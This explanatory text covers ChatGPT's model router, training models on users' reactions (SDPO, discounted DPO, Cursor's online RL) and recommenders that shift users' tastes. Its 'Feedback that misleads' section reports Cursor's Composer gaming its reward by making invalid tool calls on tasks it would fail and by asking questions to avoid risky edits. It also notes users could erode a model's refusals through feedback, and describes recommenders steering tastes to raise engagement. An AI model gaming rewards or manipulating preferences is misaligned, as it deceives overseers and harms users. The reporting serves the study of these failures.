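OpenAI's description doesn't include a formula, but a router can learn from such signals by predicting how much better the expensive model's answer would be and comparing that gain with the extra cost. Suppose a satisfactory answer is worth 10 cents to the service, and the expensive model costs 2 cents more per message, counting both computation and the user's wait. The expensive model is worth using if

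10 × (p_expensive − p_cheap) > 2

where each p is the predicted probability of a satisfactory answer. The expensive model must therefore raise that probability by more than 20 percentage points. The figures in the table are invented.

| Request | p_cheap | p_expensive | Value of the gain | Gain minus extra cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Peru | 99% | 99% | 0 cents | −2 cents | Cheap |
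| Make an email more polite | 90% | 95% | 0.5 cents | −1.5 cents | Cheap |
| Compare two contracts | 70% | 85% | 1.5 cents | −0.5 cents | Cheap |
| Plan shifts for 12 people | 40% | 85% | 4.5 cents | +2.5 cents | Expensive |

The router estimates the probabilities from past outcomes. A simple version keeps a running average for each model and type of request:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (outcome − old estimate)

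The outcome is 1 if the answer was satisfactory and 0 if it wasn't. One bad contract comparison lowers the cheap model's estimate from 70 to 69.3 percent. Eight in a row lower it to 64.6 percent, and the router then starts sending contracts to the expensive model. A neural network can make the same kind of update for many features of a message at once, so what it learns from shift plans also affects its choices for exam timetables.

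Like a bandit learner, a router trained this way can miss improvements in options it has stopped choosing. Once all shift plans go to the expensive model, the router gets no new outcomes for the cheap one. If an update raises the cheap model's success on shift plans from 40 to 75 percent, the expensive model's advantage shrinks to 10 points and every shift plan now wastes a cent, but the router has no data showing this. Users who manually switch to the model the router rejected supply some of the missing evidence.

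### Complaints, manual modes and withdrawal

Many users disliked the new system from the first weekend. Some missed older models that had served them as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and others objected that they could not control which model answered. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, pointed to a cause besides the router, telling Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

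OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, and on 12 August it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-4o also returned for paying users. OpenAI had sharply cut the reasoning model quota for Plus, a paid plan, but now allowed subscribers 3,000 messages a week. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* that some users suspected the router existed to steer costly requests to cheaper models.

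Shortly after the launch, however, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. The average user therefore got more reasoning than before, though a heavy user could still have got less because of the lower quota. The figures also suggest that few people chose a reasoning model when they had to select it themselves. They don't show whether the extra reasoning improved the answers.

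On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. They then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice", and told the magazine *WIRED* that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gave another reason. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, so choice, speed and cost all favoured the change, and outsiders can't tell how much each counted.

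Paying subscribers kept the router longer, but OpenAI made it less prominent. In March 2026, it moved Auto into a settings menu under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro, its individual plans above Go. The notice gave no reason.

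### Conversations that showed distress

OpenAI also used the router for safety. By early October 2025, the router was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, regardless of how hard the user's question was.

On 3 October, OpenAI began routing conversations involving distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of Thinking, because Instant answered faster. It had updated Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services, and it reported that Instant now handled such conversations as well as Thinking did. The change applied to people who had selected Auto and to those who had selected another model without reasoning, so the router could override a manual choice.

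The December withdrawal removed this safety routing for free and Go users. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks, but such benchmarks score a model's replies and don't measure how people fare after reading them. The change may have made little practical difference, because distressed users had been getting an Instant model since October.

OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro in 2026 but kept it for safety. One likely reason is that someone with a hard question can be expected to pick a higher thinking level, while someone in distress probably won't search a menu for the most suitable model. An unnecessary safety switch also does less harm than a missed one.

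### How ChatGPT selects a model in late 2026

Most users now choose a thinking level in ChatGPT, and one model serves several levels. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* (December 2026) lists the levels as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, with a separate Pro option that runs a different model. Mynavi News reported in *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) that GPT-6.2 began to replace GPT-6 at these four levels on 23 November, though users can still select GPT-6. Plus subscribers can choose levels up to High.

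Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions. It gives the same small model more time instead of using a larger one. That model is GPT-5.6 Luna according to OpenAI's help page, but GPT-6 Luna according to its release notes for 7 October.

Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer works for some users. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote on an earlier version of the help page that such a request would not raise the thinking level on Plus and Pro.

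Automatic selection survives in several places:

- In Business, a plan for companies, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant selected. This may use up the user's reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, and users can adjust it in their settings.
- Administrators of larger organizations may have their own routing controls, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains. In mid-2026, OpenAI let them redirect Auto's reasoning requests to Thinking mini, which used no credits. The same question could therefore get a different model depending on the employer's settings.
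- When a user reaches a limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking.
- ChatGPT Voice, which holds spoken conversations, can call on a separate model when it needs to search or work through a harder question.

### What a manual switch reveals

OpenAI listed switches between models as the first of its training signals, but people may switch because the answer was poor or slow, because they want to save their quota, or because they always use the same mode. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has saved a user's choice of thinking time and applied it to later questions, so one decision can look like several separate choices.

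Suppose 10 percent of the fast model's answers are poor, and users switch to the reasoning model after 30 percent of the poor answers and, out of habit or curiosity, after 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 switches follow a poor answer and 45 follow a good one, so only 40 percent of switches follow a poor answer. Not switching isn't clear approval either, since 70 of the 925 answers without a switch are poor.

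If the company then raises the quota for reasoning, users may switch after 10 percent of the good answers instead of 5. Switches rise from 75 to 120 per 1,000, although the answers are no worse. A system that treated switches as complaints would falsely detect a decline in the fast model. OpenAI changed its quotas and menus repeatedly, so what a switch indicated probably changed several times while the router was learning from it.

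Users also can't react to a choice they don't notice. In mid-2026, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT might not show any sign of reasoning when Instant passed a request to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. People who never open the menu don't switch models, so the signal from switching comes mostly from a minority with strong views on models.

Of the three signals, measured correctness is the least affected by habit and impatience, but it is available mainly for questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. For advice or writing, the router must rely more on preference, and people may prefer a quick answer without knowing that a slower one would have been right. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of its thinking-time settings because it had observed users preferring faster responses. It also cut the Extended setting by mistake and restored it in early February.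 A system that learns from such preferences will tend to think less, even where thinking more would help.

### Routers for changing prices and models

An announced price change is the easiest kind of change to handle if the router keeps its quality predictions separate from cost. In the example above, cutting the extra cost from 2 cents to 1 lowers the required gain from 20 points to 10, so the router sends the contract comparison to the expensive model without retraining.

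Training can also teach a router to respond to prices. *MeterRouter* (2026) assigns a model to each agent in systems where several AI agents work on a question. During training, the router answered the same questions with the same budgets while the price of one model, gpt-oss-120b, was a tenth of normal, normal or ten times normal. The training compared each attempt only with others at the same price, so the router wasn't penalized just because a price was high. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

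| Price of gpt-oss-120b | Questions on which the first agent used it | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of normal | 92.1% | 75.0% | $0.09 |
| Normal | 23.2% | 68.2% | $0.21 |
| Ten times normal | 0% | 67.1% | $0.15 |

When the model's price rose to ten times normal, the router stopped using it, accuracy fell by about one point, and spending dropped below its earlier level. But the test used only prices that had appeared in training, and the router receives the price as an input, whereas a drop in quality usually comes without notice.

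*ParetoBandit* (2026) addresses both problems with a router that keeps learning during use. Companies that sell access to models sometimes update them without announcing it. The paper reports no known published router that explicitly handled such changes by discounting old results or by using only recent ones (a sliding window), the standard remedies in bandit problems. The operator sets a maximum average cost per request, and a controller keeps the router within that limit by adjusting how heavily it weighs cost. In the example above, doubling that weight would raise the required gain from 20 points to 40. When prices fall, the controller frees money for better models. The operator can also add or remove models while the system runs.

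Even so, a fall in satisfaction doesn't show whether the router is sending requests to the wrong model or one of the models has become worse. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes audits that run the same requests through all the approved models and score the answers. If the expensive model used to solve 85 of 100 shift plans and now solves 55, the model has changed. If the scores are the same as before, the router is at fault. The audits don't have to cover every request, and they provide results from the models the router didn't choose.

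The same paper points out that a model can change in some respects and not others. An update may make it better at programming but wordier, which a single quality score per model would hide. Routing decisions also affect one another when they share a budget, because an expensive answer in the morning can leave too little money for a harder question in the afternoon.

### One model or several

A router judges difficulty from the question, but some questions turn out to be harder than they look. A single model that varies its own effort can discover this partway through and keep thinking. Using a single model also keeps style and knowledge consistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he suspected but could not confirm that GPT-5 sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and contradicted itself as a result.

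OpenAI planned from the beginning to merge GPT-5's abilities into a single model. By November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did some reasoning on harder questions, while the router still chose between it and GPT-5.1 Thinking, so two mechanisms were estimating the difficulty of the same message.

The case for using several models is partly practical. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, argues that it is hard to build one model that is best at everything, and that a company can upgrade one part of a routed system without retraining the rest. You adds that older models can keep answering questions about facts that don't change. A small model is also usually cheaper per word than a large one that thinks briefly, which matters when most questions are easy.

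Later releases contradict You's other argument, that single models had stopped improving much. GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT less than seven weeks after GPT-6. In OpenAI's internal tests, it raised scores from 47.4 to 71.7 percent for image understanding, and from 52 to 65 percent for professional tasks at the lowest reasoning effort.

That last gain is also a problem for anyone who has learned when to use a higher level, because some tasks that needed more thinking with GPT-6 no longer need it with GPT-6.2. A router's old estimates go out of date in the same way. If the choice is built into the model, the two can be updated together, but the model still has to learn when more thinking is worth the wait, and its signals are as ambiguous as the router's.

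GPT-6 instead makes waiting less of a problem, because it can start to answer while it continues to think and then add what it finds. If long waits drove people away from the router, this may do more to make automatic reasoning acceptable than better predicting which questions need it.

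## Updating a model from its users' reactions

A company can change a model while people are using it by adjusting its parameters to fit their reactions. The change applies to every later conversation without taking up room in the context window, but nobody can undo it by deleting a note. It can also alter answers unrelated to the feedback, because the same parameters produce tax advice, poems and computer code.

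Each update needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, a rule that turns the signal into new parameter values, and a check that the new version hasn't lost other abilities. The signal is hard to get because people seldom rate answers, although they often reply to them.

### How a reply becomes a training signal

Suppose a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a language model can usually correct itself after reading such a complaint.

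Their system shows the model the original question again, this time with the user's reply in the prompt, marked as a future message. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the system goes through the old answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compares two probabilities:

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

Here x is the conversation up to the question, y_i is token i of the answer, and o is the user's reply. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 90 percent without the complaint and 95 percent with it. Then A is about +0.05. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60 percent without the complaint and 3 percent with it, its A is −3. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive A and lowers that of tokens with a negative A, in proportion to the size of A. The next time someone asks for YES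 or NO, the model is more likely to stop after one word.

The method is called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) because the same model is both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the user's reply. It doesn't require ratings, a second answer for comparison or a separate model to score answers.

SDPO also doesn't need to separate feedback from other messages. When a user received a draft email and then asked "What is 27*4?", A was close to zero for every token, so the draft had almost no effect on the parameters. When a user asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative values. However, SDPO makes the model more formal in similar conversations even if the user meant the request to apply only to that email. SDPO also can't teach a model to do anything it can't already do when told.

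### Preferences added and reversed

The longest test of adaptation used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user. Over 1,500 interactions, the user introduced three preferences in turn, on matters such as emojis and filler praise, with 500 interactions for each. Haiku also judged the model by comparing its answers to 256 new prompts with those from the version saved when each preference was introduced.

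The model adopted each new preference and kept the earlier ones. It learned from replies in batches of 32, so each preference had only about 16 updates to take effect. But the three preferences were compatible, so learning one did not require unlearning another. For example, a model can leave out both emojis and praise.

A second test, with the smaller Qwen3-4B, did create a conflict by reversing the simulated user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The model soon reversed what it had learned. SDPO has no change detector, and it didn't need one here because it used each batch of replies only once, so none of the new training data after the change supported the old style.

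In another test, without a flip, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85 percent of comparisons after only 50 interactions, or about three updates. It matched or beat a copy of the model with the user's preferences written into its prompt.

The model would learn more slowly from real users, because the simulated user commented on every answer, and only on the preference under test. The judge had instructions to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so these tests can't show whether the answers stayed accurate.

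Kleine Buening and colleagues checked other abilities in a separate experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 logged conversations in which users had given some sign of feedback, such as a correction, and then repeated the training with 14,000 picked at random.

| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
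| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and programming (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations improved every score, while training on the random ones improved three and slightly lowered the other two. Qwen3-4B, trained on the selected conversations, gained 8.2 points on general requests, but its score on mathematics and programming fell from 9.0 to 7.8. An update that makes users like a model more can therefore make it worse at tasks they seldom mention.

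The users' replies were essential. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead lowered its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of those answers came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

A more common kind of training data is a stored set of comparisons, in which people chose between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on these choices. If they were collected over a year, some may reflect tastes that have since changed, but DPO gives them the same weight as recent ones.

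Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount, as some bandit learners do with old rewards. Their non-stationary DPO minimizes

loss = −sum over comparisons i of γ^(T − t_i − 1) × log σ(h_i)

h_i = τ × log( π(a_i | x_i) / π_ref(a_i | x_i) ) − τ × log( π(b_i | x_i) / π_ref(b_i | x_i) )

For prompt x_i, a_i is the chosen answer and b_i the rejected one. π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before training. h_i measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, scaled by a constant τ. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) converts h_i into the probability that a person would make this choice. T is the current time step and t_i is the step at which the person made the comparison. With γ = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

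In two of their experiments, Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 and data from 100 time steps. The newest comparison has a weight of 1, and the weight halves every 13.5 steps, so a comparison 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. The weight halves in about two weeks if a step is a day, and in about three months if a step is a week. All 100 steps together count as much as about 20 steps at full weight, so the method gives up about four-fifths of the data's total weight to favor recent comparisons.

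The exchange helps most when the change is recent. The table shows the share of training weight on comparisons made after a sudden change.

| Change at step | Share under ordinary DPO | Share with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the change comes at step 81 and reverses most preferences, ordinary DPO learns the old preferences because they make up four-fifths of the data. Son and colleagues simulated such changes in tests with Llama-2-7B by labelling the early comparisons with one automatic judge and the later ones with another. The discounted version was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting the new choices.

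The gains were smaller when survey opinions shifted gradually from those of one country to those of another. Discounted DPO was right more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO and 50 percent for guessing. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend hardly helped. With no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO, but that dataset had 10,000 comparisons, and discounting probably hurts more when data are scarce.

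As with a bandit learner's window, the right discount depends on a rate of change that nobody knows in advance. For one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the position of the change point, which a system in use wouldn't know. The formula also discounts every old comparison equally, including those that people would make the same way today. The resulting model is current only on the day of training, so the developer has to keep collecting comparisons and retraining.

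### Cursor's releases every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, continuously trains its Tab model on users' reactions. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company uses acceptances and rejections to train the model.

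The model should suggest something only if the programmer is reasonably likely to want it. Cursor's simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15 on average. A model that maximizes this reward therefore shows no suggestion whose chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. The reward in actual use also depends on the suggestion's size.

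The training method, a policy gradient, makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized actions less likely. It is valid only for actions chosen by the version being trained, so each update makes the existing data out of date, even if users react the same way as before. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to get data for the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

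The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30 percent. Accepted code may still be wrong, though, and a programmer may delete it a minute later.

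In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the parameters, tests the new version and releases it if no test score has dropped significantly. In a comparison on live users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

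Composer 2.5, a later model released in May 2026, was trained with a method close to SDPO, but with a hint in place of the user's reply. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and used the model's changed probabilities as the teacher. This corrects the step that went wrong, which a single reward at the end of a long task doesn't identify.

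### Feedback that misleads

Cursor's training of its Composer model twice rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Invalid calls therefore never led to a penalty, and the model began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

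The second case is harder to recognize as a fault because clarifying questions are useful when a request is unclear. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so a reply that asked a question instead of editing couldn't be penalized for bad code. Composer began to edit less and ask more questions, using them to put off risky work. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

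Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users, who complain, than in simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Complaints help only if they affect the reward. In the first case Cursor had discarded the relevant examples, and in the second the reward didn't penalize avoiding the work.

Users can also deliberately skew the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers. A few dozen consistent replies were enough to change the style of Qwen3-4B, so a persistent user might weaken its refusals in much the same way. Kleine Buening's team suggests adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, to guide how the teacher interprets the feedback, but hasn't tested this.

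### One shared model or parameters for each person

Cursor's updates produce one model for everyone, which suits the average user. If 60 percent of programmers want comments in their code and 40 percent don't, their combined feedback favours comments, and one person changing their mind barely affects it. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organizations. Other researchers go further and store separate parameters for each person.

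| Method | Stored for each person | When it updates |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | About 20,000 numbers, read before each prompt | After every round of interactions |
| SPRInG | A small adapter and up to 50 past texts | After each period, on 30% of the new texts |
| WASP | 8.7 MB, from which a network writes an adapter | When the current adapter predicts badly |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a larger model without changing it.

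*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses sparse feedback. Its system trains a short list of numbers for each user to predict that user's comments, and trains the model to predict the score the user would give. When the user gives no feedback, the system uses the predicted score as the reward. In tests with 256 simulated users, the untrained model scored an average of 2.36 out of 10. With training, the average was 4.58 when users commented on a quarter of the answers and 4.74 when they commented on three-quarters. Tripling the feedback therefore added little, because the predictions made up for most of the missing feedback.

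When two answers differed clearly, the predicted scores ranked them as the user did 72.6 percent of the time. However, predictions learned before a change can keep rewarding the old preference when the user gives no feedback. COPE recovered quickly in simulated shifts, though its performance dropped at first when users moved to entirely new subjects. It updates the shared model, so one person's feedback affects everyone else.

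SPRInG, Kim and Kim's method, leaves the shared model alone and chooses which of a user's texts to learn from. It scores each new text by

S = log p_base − log p_adapted + α × log p_base

where p_adapted is the probability of the text according to the model with the user's adapter and p_base its probability without the adapter. A text scores high if the adapter doesn't yet help to predict it. The last term lowers the score of text that the base model finds implausible, such as gibberish. SPRInG then trains on the top 30 percent.

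Their results also show that training on a user's whole history can hurt performance. They scored generated abstracts by word overlap with what the researchers actually wrote. An adapter trained repeatedly on a growing history scored 0.319 in the first period after the initial history and 0.282 in the fourth, below the 0.298 of a model without any adapter. Since the test used each period's newest texts, the decline was more a failure to learn new abilities than a loss of old ones. An adapter trained only on the current period's texts stayed near 0.32.

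Kim and Kim report a gain of 8 percent from training on the selected 30 percent instead of on everything, 0.324 against 0.300. But their score for "everything" is the same as the score for the growing history. Selection gained very little over training on all of the current period's texts, which averaged 0.319. Consulting the stored past texts while writing helped more, raising the score from 0.324 to 0.351. SPRInG always trains on the same share of the new texts, regardless of how much the user has changed.

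*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector instead. For each batch of new texts, it calculates how much worse the model predicts them with the adapter than without it. It adds these differences to a running score, as CUSUM does, and updates the adapter when the score reaches a threshold. Such a score could miss a change that leaves the adapter out of date but still better than none.

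WASP uses a shared network, trained once for all users, to generate a new adapter in a single pass from the new texts and the user's 8.7 MB of stored data. With 20,000 tokens of history, retraining a user's own adapter took over 100 times as much computation. A million users would need 8.7 terabytes of storage.

The first batch of texts produced most of the benefit. On product reviews, word overlap was 0.279 without personalization, 0.329 with an adapter made once and 0.336 with continued updates. In a separate test with film ratings, WASP adapted to preferences that had reversed and kept the ones missing from the new data. Plain discounting can't do this, but the test covered only one update and explicit preferences about film genres.

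A system can also adapt to a person without changing the language model or adding an adapter. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) summarizes product reviews using weights for each shopper on themes such as durability and value for money. Ratings of each summary adjust the weights, which determine which review sentences to include, and an unmodified model writes the summary from those sentences. Because the model isn't retrained, it can't lose abilities through forgetting, but the system can learn only preferences that its themes can express.

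### Testing a model that keeps changing

A test before release can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone moves that score by about 1.3 points, so a loss of 0.1 points per release is too small to detect in any single comparison. With a release every five hours, the loss would reach 3 points in about six days. Comparing each version with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

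Live measurements have a different weakness, because users' reactions can change even if the model doesn't, as with manual switches in ChatGPT. Cursor's comparison between versions in use avoids this problem if both serve similar users at the same time, but it doesn't show how the model's behaviour and its users' habits affect each other over months.

Personal parameters make testing even harder because a company can't run its full tests on a million adapters after every update. WASP is easier to test because a single network generates all its adapters. A company could test that network in advance on many invented histories, including hostile ones, whereas an adapter trained separately on one person's data may have faults that no other adapter has.

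## Recommenders that change the tastes they learn

Updating a model from its users' reactions works best if those reactions show what people already want. But a recommender, a program that chooses which films, posts or products each user sees, also influences what that user wants. Someone who keeps seeing horror films may acquire a taste for them, and their later reactions then partly reflect the recommender's earlier choices.

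A system rewarded for satisfying users over a long period can increase its reward by finding items that suit a user's taste or by shifting that taste towards something easier to satisfy.

### How steering pays

Suppose a film service scores a viewer's engagement each evening. She prefers documentaries, which score 6, to thrillers, which score 4. But watching one thriller would change her taste, and from then on thrillers would score 9 and documentaries 3.

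| Plan | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Total | Total by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Two thrillers | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

A recommender that looks only one evening ahead picks a documentary, while one that maximizes the total over both evenings picks two thrillers. Over ten evenings, the second recommender's lead grows to 85 against 60. Through reinforcement learning, it can learn to steer her without being programmed to, by finding in other viewers' histories that an early thriller tends to raise later engagement.

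In the service's records, this steering looks like ordinary preference drift. A change detector would correctly report that the viewer's taste had changed. An online update would fit the new taste, and thrillers would then be the best choice even for a recommender that looks only one evening ahead. A viewer who tired of documentaries without any steering could leave the same record. *RAIE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for users whose interests move, for example from mystery films to horror. It sorts viewing histories into regions of similar interest and retrains only the region that has drifted. This follows the change efficiently, but a viewing history doesn't show whether earlier recommendations caused it.

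### Penalizing the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' tastes. They compare these estimated shifts with "natural" shifts, meaning how tastes would have changed without the recommender. Natural shifts can't be observed directly, so they approximate them with a feed of randomly chosen items.

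Their penalty comes from scoring the same choices against three sets of tastes:

score = engagement under the tastes the recommender produces + engagement under the initial tastes + engagement under the natural tastes

In the film example, if the viewer's taste would have stayed the same without the recommender, two thrillers score 13 + 8 + 8 = 29 and two documentaries score 36, so steering her toward thrillers no longer raises the recommender's score. If a random feed would also have given her a liking for thrillers by the second evening, the thrillers score 13 + 8 + 13 = 34 and the documentaries 12 + 12 + 9 = 33. The penalty therefore allows some changes that would have happened anyway.

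To calculate the score, the system has to estimate tastes that it can't observe. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next taste, and training improves the estimate by testing how well it predicts the next choice, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. The network can then simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that doesn't exist yet by repeatedly generating a choice and adding it to the user's history.

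They tested the method on simulated users because only simulation let them compare the estimates with true tastes. The simulation represents tastes and items as directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The table gives the average total over ten steps. "Short-term" recommenders maximize immediate reward, and "long-term" ones plan ahead.

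| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement and moved nearly everyone's tastes to the same region of the circle, while a random feed let tastes drift in the opposite direction. The long-term recommender's suggestions had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The short-term recommender had a similar but weaker effect, so a system can shift tastes without planning to.

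The penalized recommenders were bound to do better on the sum because they had trained on it, so their loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty lowered the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that earns money from engagement is unlikely to agree.

The penalty worked almost as well when training used estimated tastes instead of true ones, with a true sum of 15.52. The estimates overrated the recommender without a penalty, giving it 7.17 when its true sum was 3.36, but they still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from steering tastes, and they acknowledge that not every real service has this property.

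### Whose preferences count

The penalty treats initial and natural tastes as safe without explaining why they should count for more than the tastes a user ends up with. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make this choice explicit. They extend the standard description of a decision problem so that the person's reward function can change along with the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

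Here θ is the person's current state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability of the next state of the world s′ and the next state of mind θ′ after action a, and R_θ is the reward as the person in state θ would judge it. This model is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not. At first, Bob scores each day with conspiracy content at −100 and each day without it at 10. Seeing the content turns him into a believer, who scores days with it at 100 and days without it at −100. After one day without the content, he returns to his original state.

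If each day is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three days of conspiracy content score −100, 100 and 100, a total of 100, while three days without it total 30. Over H days, conspiracy content has the higher total if −100 + 100(H − 1) > 10H, which is true when H is 3 or more. But by his original preferences, three days of conspiracy content total −300, and by his preferences as a believer, three days without it total −300, so no feed is best by both.

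The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgment a system should maximize.

| Whose judgment counts | Bob's feed over three days | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Conspiracies | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Conspiracies | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence pays even over one day |
| The person at the start | None | Locks in early views; a Bob who starts as a believer stays one |
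| The person as they would have become without the system | None | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences evolve | None | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | None | Misses delayed harm, such as loss of trust after clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
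| Every version the person could become | None | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under the rule that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences, a system can still gain by changing those preferences, even though it ignores the new ones. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he won't pursue it unprompted. By his initial judgment, the assistant should push him into it. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores every further day at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved at the start.

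Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A one-day horizon protects Bob but favours clickbait, which raises engagement today and makes users trust the service less tomorrow. With a longer horizon, the system accounts for that lost trust but also has a reason to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes reward as judged at each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

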